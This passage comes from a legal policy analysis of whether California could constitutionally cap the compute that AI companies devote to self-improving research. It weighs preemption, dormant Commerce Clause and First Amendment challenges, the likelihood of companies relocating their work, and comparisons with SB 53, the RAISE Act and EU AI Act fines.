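Even without a new statute, the federal government could argue that a cap interferes with foreign policy. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law on Holocaust-era insurance because it conflicted with the President's approach to settling insurance claims with European governments. A cap could face the same objection if the United States and China agreed on how fast AI research should go. So far, their reported agreement on "joint guardrails" is too vague for a state law to conflict with it.

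California could also weaken a cap by copying SB 53's exceptions. According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 exempts developers wherever it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If a cap included that clause, a company whose federal contract required rapid improvements to a model could argue that the limit did not apply to that work.

### Whether California may limit research in other states

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

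The main precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever farmers raised them. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers there bore most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected such a broad rule, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the case.

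For a cap, much depends on what the law forbids. Consider two versions:

- A developer may not sell a model in California if it exceeded the cap while building it.
- A developer that does business in California may not exceed the cap anywhere.

The first resembles the pork law, because it sets a condition on sales inside the state. The second directly regulates research that might take place entirely in Texas. A company would cite *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, struck down the part of a state law that made Californian sellers pay royalties to artists on art sold in other states.

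California could reply that *Ross* weakened the earlier decision. It could also cite *Flynt v. Bonta* (2025), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge to rules that restrict California card room owners from investing in certain casinos elsewhere. But those rules apply to people who want a California gambling licence. AI companies do not need a state licence, so a cap would have a stronger basis if the legislature required one.

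Courts could strike down even the sales version if its burden on interstate trade clearly outweighed its local benefits. *Ross* left it unclear how courts should apply this test. Five justices thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden, but one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, still voted to dismiss the case because she thought judges could not weigh economic costs against moral benefits.

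An AI company could estimate the cost of months of delay in dollars, while California would be defending a reduction in the risk of a disaster that has never happened. If a judge did weigh the two, the state would need evidence that its particular cap makes people safer. A finding of danger would supply some of that evidence, so a cap that started only after such a finding would be easier to defend than one that applied from the first day.

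### Whether a cap would restrict speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict speech and to compel it. Senator Becker's bill raises both issues because it would limit what companies do with their chips and require them to publish reports.

Courts are already considering a similar reporting rule, California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law compels speech and takes trade secrets without compensation, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. A federal judge declined to block the law. The judge found that it probably compelled only commercial speech, because the summaries help people decide which model to use, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026). States have more freedom to require commercial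 disclosures.

xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", reports Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In July Bonta told the Ninth Circuit that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The legal publication Lawfare expects the outcome to influence how courts treat other AI transparency laws.

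Becker's reports fit the commercial-speech argument less well. A customer might want to know how much a company spends on safety, but has little use for the number of chip-hours that went into experiments. Another difficulty is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit sided against a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. Chip-hour reports are less open to that objection because a company would not have to give an opinion on a contentious subject. Filing them confidentially would also weaken a trade-secret claim.

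The limits themselves raise a harder question, because courts have treated computer code as both speech and conduct. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that encryption source code was expression and the government could not require a licence to publish it abroad. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, so it is not binding. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the government may regulate what code does if the rule serves a substantial purpose and does not burden much more speech than necessary.

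California would rely on the second approach. Under a compute-share cap, researchers could still write any program, publish it and discuss their ideas, but they could not run more than a certain amount of one kind of work on the company's chips, much as a factory may not run a machine beyond its pollution limit.

A company's best reply is that the government can suppress speech by restricting what people need to produce it. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on ink and paper, partly because only a few large newspapers had to pay it. A cap on five AI laboratories would also single out a few organisations that produce information. But the tax fell on materials used for publishing, and most experiments inside an AI company are never made public. The cap would also target the danger posed by the resulting models' capabilities,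 regardless of the ideas the research expresses.

This makes a compute limit easier to defend in court than a ban on particular activities. A law that stopped engineers from using AI to write software would come much closer to restricting expression. The Supreme Court has not decided how the First Amendment applies to AI training experiments, so either side could win.

Recent rulings on other technology laws are somewhat encouraging for the state. A federal judge declined to block California's restrictions on personalised social media feeds, finding that Google, Meta and TikTok had not shown that the law violated their First Amendment rights, according to Law360's *Google, Meta, Tiktok Still Subject To Calif. Feed Algorithm Law*. xAI also failed to block a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. That ruling matters less here because the judge relied mainly on xAI's three-month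 delay in suing and did not assess whether its free speech claim was likely to succeed, as AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* explains.

### Whether companies could move the research away

Training runs are easy to move out of California, since an engineer in San Francisco can start one on chips in Texas. OpenAI already uses a large data centre in Abilene, Texas. A cap that covered only chips in California would miss much of the industry's computing. The state could instead cover research that people direct from California, wherever the chips are.

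Companies would find it harder to move their researchers, many of whom have homes and families near San Francisco. But as models take over more of the research, fewer people have to move. If a project that once needed 500 researchers needs only 20 to supervise its agents, the company could run it from a small office in Nevada. So a rule based on where people work would be weakest for the most automated research, which supporters of a cap worry about most.

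The table shows when each kind of rule would still apply after a move, assuming that the courts upheld it.

| What the company does | Rule for research directed from California | Rule for sales in California | Rule for California corporations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves training runs or data centres | Still applies | Still applies | Still applies |
| Moves the research staff as well | No longer applies | Still applies | Still applies |
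| Moves its headquarters as well | No longer applies | Still applies | Applies until it reincorporates |
| Also stops selling in California | No longer applies | No longer applies | Applies until it reincorporates |

Incorporation would be a poor basis for a cap because OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, so a rule for California corporations would not cover them. The apparent advantage of such a rule is that it would keep applying to a company that moves out of the state. California does have some influence over OpenAI, because Attorney General Rob Bonta's office supervises its charitable assets and secured a commitment in 2025 that the company would stay in California. That influence does not give the state general power over research.

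A sales rule would still apply to most AI companies that left California, because few would want to give up more than a tenth of the American population as customers. But like any rule that applies only at release, it would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use.

The legislature could both apply the cap to research directed from California and bar sales of models built in breach of it. If a court struck down one rule, the other could remain, provided the statute made its parts severable, as SB 53 does.

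### What the European Union and New York can do

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar to SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but like SB 53, it does not limit self-improvement.

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators much more power. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, and restrict or withdraw them from the European market. Its fines also grow with a company's revenue.

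| Law | Maximum fine | For a company with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or 0.005% |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million, or 0.015% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | $600 million, or 3% |

The European law would still be an incomplete template for a cap. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer with a model on sale has to manage serious risks from that model's development, but a separate model that the company uses only to build the next one might fall outside the law. California would have to cover internal use explicitly.

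Enforcing a cap would also require larger fines than SB 53's. Suppose that breaking the cap for 30 days is worth $200 million to a company and that the state has a 50% chance of catching it. The fine would have to exceed $400 million to make the violation unprofitable on average. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, the company would owe only $30 million even if each day counted as a separate violation. A fine of 3% of revenue would be enough for a company with $20 billion in revenue, since it would owe $600 million.
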